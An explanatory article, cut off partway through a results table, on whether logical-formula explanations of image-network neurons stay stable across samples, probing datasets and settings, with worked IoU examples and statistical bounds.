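# Are Logical Explanations of Neurons Stable Enough to Control Models Predictably?

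## Neurons, probing datasets and logical formulas

A logical explanation of a neuron is a formula built from human concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that describes the inputs to which one unit of a neural network responds most strongly. Such explanations are part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, gave a procedure for finding these formulas automatically. They also wanted to use the formulas to change a network's output predictably. For example, if people know that a neuron responds to water that isn't blue, they might be able to predict how changing the water's colour will change the output.

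Their evidence for that last step was a handful of hand-built examples. In a public report, one referee for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, found "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements, tables, or graphs". No one can rely on the formulas for control unless a neuron keeps its formula when circumstances change and acting on the formula has the expected effect.

### Neurons and activations

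A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers passed between layers should stand for. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs.

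In a convolutional image network, each unit is a small filter that slides across the picture and outputs a grid of numbers. A high value in the top left of the grid means that the filter responded strongly to something in the top left of the picture. Researchers count the filter and its grid, together called a "channel", as a single neuron. The image network that Mu and Andreas studied is a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the scene categories of the Places365 dataset, such as kitchens, coasts and corridors. Its last convolutional layer has 512 neurons.

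### Annotations and probing datasets

To connect a neuron with human concepts, researchers need pictures annotated with what appears where. The annotation for "water" is a mask, a grid with a 1 at every pixel that shows water and a 0 everywhere else. A probing dataset is a collection of examples annotated this way, and the concept set is the fixed list of concepts the annotations cover.

The standard probing dataset for images is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets for *Network Dissection* (2017). It has labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and one pixel can carry several of them. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels mark a specific region of the image, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

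Researchers often probe a network with data other than its training set. Places365, for example, labels each photograph only with a scene category, which is enough to train a classifier but doesn't show where in the image a river is. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) therefore includes experiments that probe a Places365 network with two other image collections, COCO-Stuff and Pascal-Context. Drawing masks by hand to mark where each concept appears takes a lot of work, but a computer vision model can do it instead. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used such a model to mark 1,825 concepts.

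The concept set limits the explanations because a formula can only name concepts that someone has annotated. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that responds to vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Anyone who took that formula at face value would look for a theme that links cradles with buses.

### One concept per neuron

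Network Dissection, the method of the 2017 paper, gives each neuron the single concept that fits it best. It needs no further training, only one pass of the probing images through the network, and it goes like this:

1. Collect the neuron's activations at every position of every probing image.
2. Find the activation threshold, the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of those positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the annotation masks, and mark a position as "on" if its value reaches the threshold. The neuron now has a mask of its own.
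4. Compare the neuron's mask with the mask of each concept, and keep the concept with the highest score.

The score is intersection over union, or IoU. Write M for the set of positions where the neuron is on and C for the set of positions where the concept is present, both taken over the whole dataset. Then

IoU = (number of positions in both M and C) / (number of positions in M or C or both).

A score of 1 means the two masks coincide, and 0 means they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept when the score exceeded 0.04, a low threshold.

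The threshold discards how strongly the neuron fires and everything that happens in the other 99.5% of positions, but the later layers of the network still use all of this. A label from Network Dissection therefore describes only the peaks of a neuron's activity.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons are sensible things to label by rotating a layer so that each new "neuron" was a random mixture of the 256 old ones. The later layers could undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated network had the same accuracy, but 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector. Individual neurons therefore line up with human concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the network's last convolutional layer as descriptive, compared with 37% in the first layer and 91% for labels written by other humans.

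### From concepts to formulas

Mu and Andreas kept the thresholds, the masks and the IoU, but widened the set of candidates to include formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Because every concept is a binary mask, every formula is one too, so the score is computed as before.

For example, a probing dataset might have ten positions, numbered 1 to 10. The neuron is on at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. The annotators marked water at 1, 2, 3 and 7, river at 4 and 8, and blue at 7 and 8.

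| Candidate | Positions it covers | Shared with the neuron | Covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| water OR river | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 4 | 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

"Water" misses position 4 and wrongly includes position 7. Adding "river" covers position 4 but also wrongly includes position 8. Positions 7 and 8 are both blue, so excluding blue gives a perfect match. Mu and Andreas found this formula for neuron 483 of their ResNet-18, though its score was far from perfect.

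With ten positions and three concepts, you can check every combination by hand. With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, according to the counting rule in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025). Each formula needs a comparison across the whole dataset. Mu and Andreas used a shortcut called beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of the ten with every concept in the list, using each connective, scores the results and keeps the best ten of those. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen maximum length.

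Beam search keeps the ten best formulas at each step because the best short formula may not lead to the best longer one. In the toy example, the best two-concept formula is "water AND NOT blue", which covers positions 1, 2 and 3 and scores 3/4. A search that kept only this formula could reach "(water AND NOT blue) OR river", with a score of 4/5, but would never find the perfect formula, because that one extends the second-best two-concept formula. A beam of two finds it. A beam of ten is safer but can still miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin found that between 10% and 40% of beam-search formulas fall short of the best available when concepts overlap.

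The same procedure works on text, given a substitute for the masks. Mu and Andreas ran 10,000 sentence pairs through a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted each neuron in the network's last hidden layer as on whenever its activation was above zero, and built formulas from concepts such as "the word *nobody* appears in the second sentence" or "the two sentences overlap by more than 50%".

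### How well the formulas fit

For the image network's 512 neurons, each neuron's best single concept, out of 1,105, had an IoU of 0.059 on average. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised this mean by 68%, to 0.099, and longer formulas added little. The gain varied widely between neurons. One neuron, which Network Dissection would label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, reached 0.17 with a ten-concept formula made up mostly of sports grounds such as pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields. Another had an IoU of 0.058 with "fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit", and adding seven more terms, one of which used "microwave" for the second time, raised it only to 0.060.

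Some of the improvement comes simply from allowing longer formulas. A search over formulas of up to ten concepts includes every one-concept formula, so its best score on the same data can't be lower. The search can add a term that happens to suit those particular images just as easily as one that captures something general about the neuron.

If the neuron and the formula cover equally many positions, an IoU of 0.099 means that the neuron is on at about 18% of the positions that satisfy the formula. That is a strong association, some 36 times the base rate, since the neuron is on at only 0.5% of positions overall. But the formula is still a poor predictor of whether the neuron is on at any given position.

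Scores are low partly because of how IoU is calculated. A neuron that is active at 0.5% of positions cannot score above 0.1 against a formula that covers 5% of them, even if every activation falls inside the formula's region. Scene labels lower scores further, since "bakery" covers the whole photograph and a neuron that activates only over the counter misses the rest. A neuron with a low score can still be a decent detector of whether an object is in the picture. In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, a neuron with an IoU of only 9% for airplanes distinguished pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, on a dataset the network had not trained on.

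*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical of the original Network Dissection results, noting that even the showcase neurons reach an IoU of at most 30% and that only a small fraction of neurons exceed 4% with any concept. Both readings can be right, because a formula may identify the kind of scene that activates a neuron and still fail to predict how the neuron will respond to a small edit to one image. Controlling a model requires predicting that response.

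Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand, along with their ten-concept formulas, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Most of these were abstractions over clearly related concepts, such as kinds of tower or things in a bathroom. Others, including the neuron for vertical rails, responded to things that look alike, although the words of the formula don't reveal the resemblance. Ten responded to a narrower version of an existing concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. The formula for one of them was "badlands OR forest needleleaf OR slot machine". These percentages depend on two people's judgment of what counts as meaningful, and a formula with ten concepts gives a sympathetic reader many chances to find a connection.

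### Two links between a formula and control

Using a formula to change a network's behaviour relies on the formula predicting when the neuron fires and on the neuron changing the output in a known way. IoU measures only the first.

In Mu and Andreas's image network, the second link is unusually easy to see because the neurons sit just before the output. The network's score for "swimming hole" is a weighted sum over the 512 neurons, so the weight between a neuron and that class gives the neuron's contribution directly. Mu and Andreas picked neurons with large weights and edited pictures to match or break the neurons' formulas, which sometimes changed the predicted scene. But any edit also reaches the other 511 neurons, and the prediction depends on the total. No single weight gives the contribution of a neuron deep inside a network, because its activation passes through many more layers before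 the output. Mu and Andreas warned against treating the explanations as causal proof.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test each of the two links in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using explanations written as English phrases. In the observational mode, they check whether the neuron activates on all the texts that an explanation picks out and on no others. In the intervention mode, they change the neuron's activation and watch the output. For example, if the explanation is "years", they could give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when the prompt mentions a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. A neuron can pass the observational test and fail this one, which means the network encodes the concept there but doesn't use it, at least for this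 task.

The concept that activates a neuron can also differ from the concept the neuron promotes in the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a similar case for a language model feature, a direction in the model's activations that plays the same role as a neuron. The feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but it promotes the idea of war in the output. The two concepts fit together in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who knew only what activates the feature might amplify it to get more business talk, and would instead promote the idea of war.

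This is not rare. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored thousands of features in two language models on how well the words most associated with a feature match the text that activates it, and on how far amplifying the feature makes the model produce those words. Features rarely scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, features tended to track the input and had almost no direct effect on the output, and in the last third the pattern reversed. These are language model features rather than neurons with formulas, so the numbers don't carry over to a ResNet. But a formula may also fail to predict a neuron's effect on the output, because the formula search, like most automatic labelling, looks only at what activates the neuron.

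### Four senses of "stable"

"Stable" means that an explanation stays the same when something else changes, and researchers change different things.

The mildest change is to draw another set of images from the same source, run the same search, and see whether the same formula scores highest. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) study this kind of stability in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* by repeatedly resampling a probing dataset. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is whether the chosen concept truly matches the neuron. A search can be stable without being faithful, since it might return the same poor formula every time. When two candidates differ by as little as 0.002, as the short and long versions of the fireplace formula did, a new sample could easily reverse their order.

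Switching to a different probing dataset is a bigger change, because the images come from another source and the concept set usually changes too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that different probing datasets led to very different explanations of the same model. Some of these differences are harmless, as when one dataset uses "sea" and another uses "ocean" for almost the same concept. A difference is more serious when the new formula picks out different images.

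The experimenter also chooses the activation threshold, the maximum formula length, the beam width and the connectives. The usual threshold is the top 0.5% of activations, but Bau and colleagues used the top 1% in their 2020 study, and neither number follows from any property of the neuron. If the formula depends on these settings, it partly reflects the experimenter's choices.

The last sense concerns training. A second network of the same kind, trained on the same data from new random weights, may be just as accurate as the first, but its neuron 483 has no particular connection with the first network's neuron 483. So the sensible question is whether any neuron in the second network has the formula, or the function, that neuron 483 had in the first.

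How much each kind of stability matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to adjust one finished model can ignore retraining but has good reason to worry about samples, datasets and settings, because the inputs the model receives in use will differ from the probing images. A developer who replaces a model every few months and wants to keep a catalogue of neurons from one version to the next also needs explanations that are stable across retraining.

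### Small networks, mostly for images

Most research on formulas uses small image networks. La Rosa and Gilpin study three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-161) and leave transformers, the design behind today's large language models, to future work. *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating explanations of neurons, says the formula method is "primarily applicable to convolutional neurons" because it needs segmentation masks.

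ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) lists an openly available language model from Xiaomi with 1 trillion parameters, roughly 90,000 times as many. Language models also represent a vast number of concepts as combinations of neuron activations (superposition). As a result, their individual neurons do not typically correspond to clean concepts, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). The share of polysemantic neurons in a large language model is therefore probably much higher than the 31% that Mu and Andreas counted in a scene classifier.

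## What sampling theory guarantees about an explanation

A formula's IoU can shift between two samples from the same source, just as a poll's results can shift between two samples of a thousand people from the same country. Much of the mathematics pollsters use to estimate the size of that shift also works for neurons. Yan and colleagues worked out how it applies to methods that label a neuron with the best match from a list.

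### Labelling a neuron as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues noticed that labelling a neuron is roughly machine learning in reverse. Training a network to recognise cats means searching through possible networks for one that agrees with fixed human labels, whereas a researcher labelling a neuron searches through possible concepts for one that matches a fixed neuron. The similarity score, such as IoU, takes the place of the training loss, and the concept set takes the place of the range of possible networks.

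The analogy helps because learning theory explains why a model that does well on its training pictures often does worse on new ones. Picking the best of many networks or concepts on a limited sample favours those that were lucky on that sample. Each concept has a score on the probing dataset and a true score, which it would get on the population of images from which the dataset was drawn. The generalisation gap is the largest amount by which any concept in the list scores better on the dataset than on the population.

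### A margin for every concept at once

Start with one concept, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and with the simplest score, accuracy. This is the share of examples on which the neuron and the concept agree, whether both are on or both are off. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the accuracy on n independent examples can stray from the true accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

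r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, r is 0.014. Halving it takes four times as many examples.

Searching over 1,105 concepts gives 1,105 chances for an unusually large error. Yan and colleagues therefore allow each concept only 1/1,105 of the total δ, so the chance that any concept's error exceeds the margin is at most δ. This changes 2/δ in the formula to 2 × 1,105/δ, which raises the margin from 0.014 to 0.023. The increase is small because the number of concepts appears inside a logarithm.

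The true score of the concept the search picks is at most the margin r below its score on the dataset. It is also at most 2r below the highest true score in the list, because the dataset score can be up to r too high for the chosen concept and up to r too low for the best one. Both bounds require a finite list of concepts, a score between 0 and 1, and images drawn independently from one distribution.

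### Why rare concepts need more data

For scores other than accuracy, only some of the examples count. IoU is a success rate within the union, so n becomes the number of examples there. (Yan and colleagues' summary of the rates defines this quantity as a fraction of the dataset, but their appendix uses counts, and only counts give sensible margins.)

AUROC is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. If a fraction ρ of the examples contain the concept, n is replaced by ρ(1 − ρ)n, which for a rare concept is close to the number of examples that contain it.

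Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that is on for 5% of examples, with a common concept present in 5% of them and with a rare one present in 0.1%. For 10,000 examples and a single concept, their formulas give these 95% margins:

| Score | Effective n, common concept | Margin | Effective n, rare concept | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| IoU | 700 | 0.051 | 501 | 0.061 |
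| AUROC | 475 | 0.062 | 10 | 0.43 |

Estimating AUROC equally well for the rare concept takes nearly fifty times as many examples. Rarity barely affects the IoU estimate, because the union always contains every example on which the neuron is on. But the minimum size of the union depends on the activation threshold. With the usual 0.5% instead of 5%, it would be 50 examples, and the margin of error could reach 0.19.

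Accuracy converges fastest but is the least informative metric. A label that applies to no examples has 95% accuracy, because this neuron is off on 95% of examples. The rare concept scores only 95.1%, although the neuron fires on nine in ten of its examples.

In simulations with 1,000 random datasets per setting, accuracy converged fastest for both concepts, and AUROC did far worse than IoU on the rare one, as the formulas predicted. For the common concept, AUROC beat IoU, although the formulas put it slightly behind. This can happen because the formulas give upper limits, some looser than others. Yan and colleagues then simulated a search over 1,000 artificial concepts, present in 0.01% to 10% of examples, and repeated it 1,000 times. The gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts. But they drew their artificial examples independently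 from a single distribution, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real probing images meet its conditions.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) shows the rare-concept problem in a real network. Its method, INVERT, searches for formulas as Mu and Andreas did but scores them by AUROC, which needs labels for whole images rather than masks. In the last convolutional layer of the Places365 ResNet-18, its three-concept formulas averaged a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.998 but an IoU of only 0.003. Without a minimum frequency, the search picks concepts so narrow that they cover only a tiny part of what activates the neuron, and a high score is also easier to get by luck when it comes from only a few images. INVERT has a setting that excludes formulas below a minimum frequency.

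### What the bound gives for formulas

Yan and colleagues applied their theory to lists of single concepts, but the candidates could also be formulas. The figure of 12 billion (1.2 × 10^10) formulas comes from La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule, which adds concepts one at a time and uses each only once. Nearly all of these formulas contain exactly three concepts. With three connectives (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are 9 × 1,105 × 1,104 × 1,103 formulas of that length. For ten concepts, the count is about 5 × 10^34.

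If the union contains 5,000 independent examples, the bound gives the following margins at 95% confidence. The typical scores are averages for the last convolutional layer of the Places365 ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas measured them for formulas of one concept and of up to ten concepts, and Bykov and colleagues measured them for formulas of up to three.

| Maximum length | Formulas | Margin r | Typical IoU | Typical IoU minus r |
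|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 | 0.033 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 0.052 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 5 × 10^34 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.008 |

Lengthening the formula from one concept to ten raises the typical score by 0.040 and the margin by 0.058, so the bound can't rule out that the whole improvement is due to chance. The guarantee that the chosen formula is within 2r of the best one is uninformative at every length, because 2r is larger than the typical score.

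These are worst-case figures. The bound treats every formula as a separate chance of error, although thousands of formulas differ by only one minor term and have nearly the same mask. Yan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't account for a success rate near 0.06 varying much less than one near 0.5. Bernstein's inequality does, and would cut the margins by a third to a half. The real generalisation gap is probably smaller still, but no formula gives its size.

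The figure of 5,000 independent examples, however, is too high. The last convolutional layer outputs a 7 × 7 grid for each picture, and the method stretches those 49 numbers over thousands of pixels, so neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call counting dependent measurements as independent "inflating the units of analysis". In their example, a researcher measures ten patients twice and treats the results as twenty data points, which lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.44. Here the independent unit is closer to a picture than a pixel. If the 5,000 positions came from 250 pictures and each picture counted once, the margin would be 0.15 for single concepts and 0.23 for formulas of three, well above the typical scores.

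Researchers can avoid the larger margin of error that comes from searching billions of formulas by choosing a formula on one half of the pictures and scoring it on the other, because the second half then tests only one candidate. This also avoids the circular analysis that Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against, in which researchers use the same data to select something and then to test it. With 5,000 independent examples in the union on the second half, the margin is 0.019 whether the formula has one concept or ten. The result is a fair estimate of the chosen formula's score, but it doesn't show that no other formula is better.

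### Resampling the probing dataset

Yan and colleagues also measured stability directly. Ideally, they would label the same neuron using many separate probing datasets, but annotated images are expensive, so they used the bootstrap, which imitates this with a single dataset. To resample 10,000 images, a computer picks one at random 10,000 times, putting it back each time. The resample contains about 63% of the original images, some more than once. The researchers run the labelling method on each of many resamples, and the share that give a neuron the same label shows how stable that label is.

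They did this 100 times for neurons of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They compared Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect, which needs no masks because it relies on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Network Dissection was more stable. On average, a neuron's most common label was chosen in 79.2% of the resamples with Network Dissection and 66.9% with CLIP-Dissect. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the concept's location in the picture.

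They also tested ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, and ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network, and the second of these reversed the order.

| Network | Network Dissection: share won by top label | CLIP-Dissect: share won by top label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

Location information can't be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection also used it on ConvNeXt, where the most common label won only slightly more than a quarter of resamples. The single label that the method normally reports is therefore close to arbitrary there. These results are all for single-concept labels, and a formula search has far more close competitors, so its top formula would probably win a smaller share of resamples.

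Since one label may be misleading, Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels, called a concept prediction set. Suppose 100 resamples give "barn" 60 times, "church" 30 times, "tower" 8 times and "silo" twice. Their procedure adds labels in order of frequency until the set accounts for at least 95 resamples, which here gives barn, church and tower. On ResNet-50, covering 90% of the resamples required 2.1 labels per neuron for Network Dissection and 3.1 for CLIP-Dissect. Resampling adds only modest computation because the network's activations are computed just once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

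### Whether the prediction sets keep their promise

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the true concept, meaning the one that best matches the neuron in the population. The theorem assumes that the true concept is in the list and beats every other concept by some fixed gap.

The list often fails the first condition, as it did for Mu and Andreas's detector of vertical rails. In a more worrying case, Bykov and colleagues' method labelled neuron 154 of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 "African chameleon". When they added 100 pictures overlaid with text, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. The neuron also feeds strongly into the network's "carton" class, so someone who trusted the chameleon label would have misjudged what the neuron does there. Resampling the original pictures could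 not have exposed the mistake, because "Chinese text" wasn't among the possible labels.

The gap condition is just as demanding. The theorem guarantees that one run finds the true concept with 95% probability only if the margin r is at most half the gap. With 1,105 concepts and 5,000 independent examples in the union, the best concept must lead the runner-up by at least 0.065. The average neuron's best score is 0.059, so a neuron with that score would fail the condition even if the runner-up scored zero.

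Statisticians have studied rankings in which no clear gap separates the candidates. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) discusses a "naive" bootstrap that recomputes each candidate's rank on every resample and builds a confidence set from the results. When candidates tie, the set's probability of containing the true rank falls below the stated confidence level and tends to zero as the number of candidates grows. Near-ties also cause problems. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) applies the standard bootstrap to a league table of schools and finds that it understates the uncertainty. Intervals from smaller resamples were 58% longer on average than the standard ones. A list of thousands of concepts or billions of formulas, many with nearly equal scores, is a hard case for this kind of procedure.

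The proof of the theorem also has a problem, because it counts errors across the 100 resamples as if they were independent experiments, each with probability at most p of picking a wrong concept. All the resamples come from the same images, so if the dataset happens to favour a wrong concept, most of them will too. For example, if every river photograph in the dataset also shows trees, a neuron for trees will look like a neuron for rivers in every resample. If the resamples were truly independent, anyone could approach certainty just by running more of them, without collecting new images.

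The printed formulas are also inconsistent. For a set that accounts for 95 of 100 resamples, with p = 0.05, the formula in the main text gives the true concept at least a 44% chance of being in the set. The formula at the end of the proof swaps p and 1 − p, which makes the chance practically zero. Redoing the count under the proof's assumption of independence gives near certainty, because the true concept could be missing only if at least 95 runs had gone wrong. That can't be right for a single dataset that itself has a 5% chance of being misleading. As of February 2026, the preprint had only one version, from 19 December 2025, so the formulas had not changed. The label frequencies remain a useful measure of sensitivity to the sample, but the coverage probability isn't reliable.

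Other researchers have sounder ways to report a set of winners. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) describes testing whether each candidate is among the best and keeping those that the test doesn't reject. This method allows ties, and its guarantee holds in the limit of large samples. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, give a weaker guarantee that needs fewer assumptions. They average the votes from many resamples and keep every candidate that would win clearly if the votes shifted slightly. If one random data point is then dropped, the new set will, with high probability, overlap the old one. The true answer needn't be among the candidates, the data needn't be independent, and the number of candidates hardly affects the guarantee. But the theorem contains a term of about 118 divided by the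 number of resamples, so a useful guarantee takes thousands of resamples instead of 100, and it covers the loss of only one data point.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to several changes at once, for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The method runs a circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsamples and keeps the components that nearly always get the same verdict. For example, suppose each subsample drops every example with a probability of 90%. It will miss all of any five changed examples 59% of the time, and in those cases the changes have no effect. Five changes can therefore move a component's share of the vote by at most 41 percentage points, so a component with more than 95% of the vote keeps its majority. The same kind of voting could protect neuron labels against a few added or removed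 pictures, but not against a wholly different dataset.

Every guarantee here has that limit, because each covers only images from the same source as the probing dataset or small edits to that dataset. For Broden, such a theorem guarantees at best the same label on more images from the same mixture of sources. It does not cover other collections, where labels do change.

### Significance tests for labels

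Low IoU scores raise the suspicion that a label fits a neuron by coincidence, so Bykov and colleagues added a significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test, to INVERT. It estimates how often a neuron unrelated to the concept would separate images with the concept from the rest as well as the labeled neuron does. For one neuron in an image transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, so chance alone would do as well about a third of the time. INVERT's own labels for that neuron all had p-values below 0.005.

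That comparison makes the method look better than it should, because INVERT chose the best of 1,473 concepts and Bykov and colleagues describe no correction for the search. If a neuron were unrelated to all the concepts, about 74 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and about 7 would have p-values below 0.005. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of candidates. This gives 0.000034 here and about 4 × 10^-12 for the 12 billion formulas in Mu and Andreas's search.

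Strong labels would pass even the threshold corrected for 1,473 concepts. Each ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and at those sample sizes an AUROC above about 0.67 is enough. But passing shows only that the neuron and the concept are associated. Bykov and colleagues report that all their later labels were significant at the 0.05 level, including "African chameleon" for the neuron that detects Chinese text.

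*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a tougher comparison. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A similar demonstration uses an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. Uncorrected tests on 300 sentences from film reviews found parts of the network that "significantly" tracked whether the review was positive.

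A correction removes that result. It doesn't remove effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in an untrained network, since random weights still pass on a good deal of information about the input. The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. For formulas, this means searching for the best formula for each neuron of an untrained ResNet-18. A trained neuron's IoU of 0.099 is evidence that training produced the concept only if the same search, with the same ten-concept limit, scores clearly lower on the untrained copy.

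## The same neurons explained with different datasets

Yan and colleagues' guarantees hold only for images from the same source as the probing dataset, but a formula meant for control must also work on images from other sources. In this section, an explanation is stable if it picks out much the same inputs whichever annotated dataset the researcher used to find it. The network stays the same, so any change in its explanations comes from the images, the annotations or the way the method combines them.

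### ADE20K against Pascal

Ramaswamy and colleagues labeled the 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 twice, once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden and have annotations for objects and parts of objects. They used Network Dissection, so each label was a single concept rather than a formula. They compared the 123 neurons that reached the usual IoU threshold of 0.04 with both datasets.

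About half of the 123 neurons got very different labels when explained with different datasets. The count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix, which lists all 123.

| Neuron | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 37 | boat | 0.043 | boat | 0.213 |
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
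| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

"Plant" and "potted plant" are similar enough to count as agreement. Neuron 37 kept its label, but its score rose fivefold. Labels with high scores are somewhat more stable, since most neurons that scored above 0.1 on ADE20K had the same or a similar label on Pascal. But neuron 446 had one of the highest ADE20K scores, and its label still changed from "pool table" to "TV monitor".

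The comparison probably makes the labels look more stable than they are, because it leaves out the 389 neurons that scored below 0.04 on at least one dataset. For example, a neuron that seems to detect horses on Pascal but nothing in particular on ADE20K isn't counted as changed.

Directions were unstable too, which matters for control because steering works by adding a direction to a model's activations. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one simple classifier per dataset to separate images that show the concept from images that don't, using the network's activations as input. The classifier's weights give a direction for the concept. The classifiers worked well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space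 of 512 neurons typically have a similarity about 0.04 above or below zero. A classifier's direction also depends on what else appears in its images, so this doesn't prove that the network represents a concept in two different ways. But steering with the "rock" direction from Pascal and steering with the one from ADE20K would change the activations in nearly unrelated ways.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated the most that each dataset could reveal about the network's behaviour. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each probing dataset to reproduce the network's own scene predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. Explanations built from the same images should do worse, because they use only the annotated concepts, while the retrained layer could use all of the network's activations. The datasets' images differ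 even within the same scene category. For example, Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. The researchers advise probing a network with images like the ones it trained on, but they admit that few suitable collections have the necessary annotations.

Altering the probing images, without switching datasets, can also change a neuron's label. The 2023 paper *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* describes doing this to make Network Dissection relabel neuron 191 of another Places365 network from "buses" to "beds".

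These relabellings have at least three possible causes, each with different consequences for control. The concept list may lack the right word, a concept may be common in one dataset and rare in the other, or the neuron may really respond to unrelated things.

### When the right word is missing

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin kept the same network (a Places365 ResNet-18), images (from ADE20K) and list of concepts, and changed only the source of the masks. They compared masks drawn by people with masks from CAT-Seg, a computer vision model that assigns each pixel a word from a given list. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

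| Activation range | Concepts shared by the two explanations | Mean IoU, human masks | Mean IoU, model masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 86% | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 5 (strongest) | 56% | 0.070 | 0.079 |

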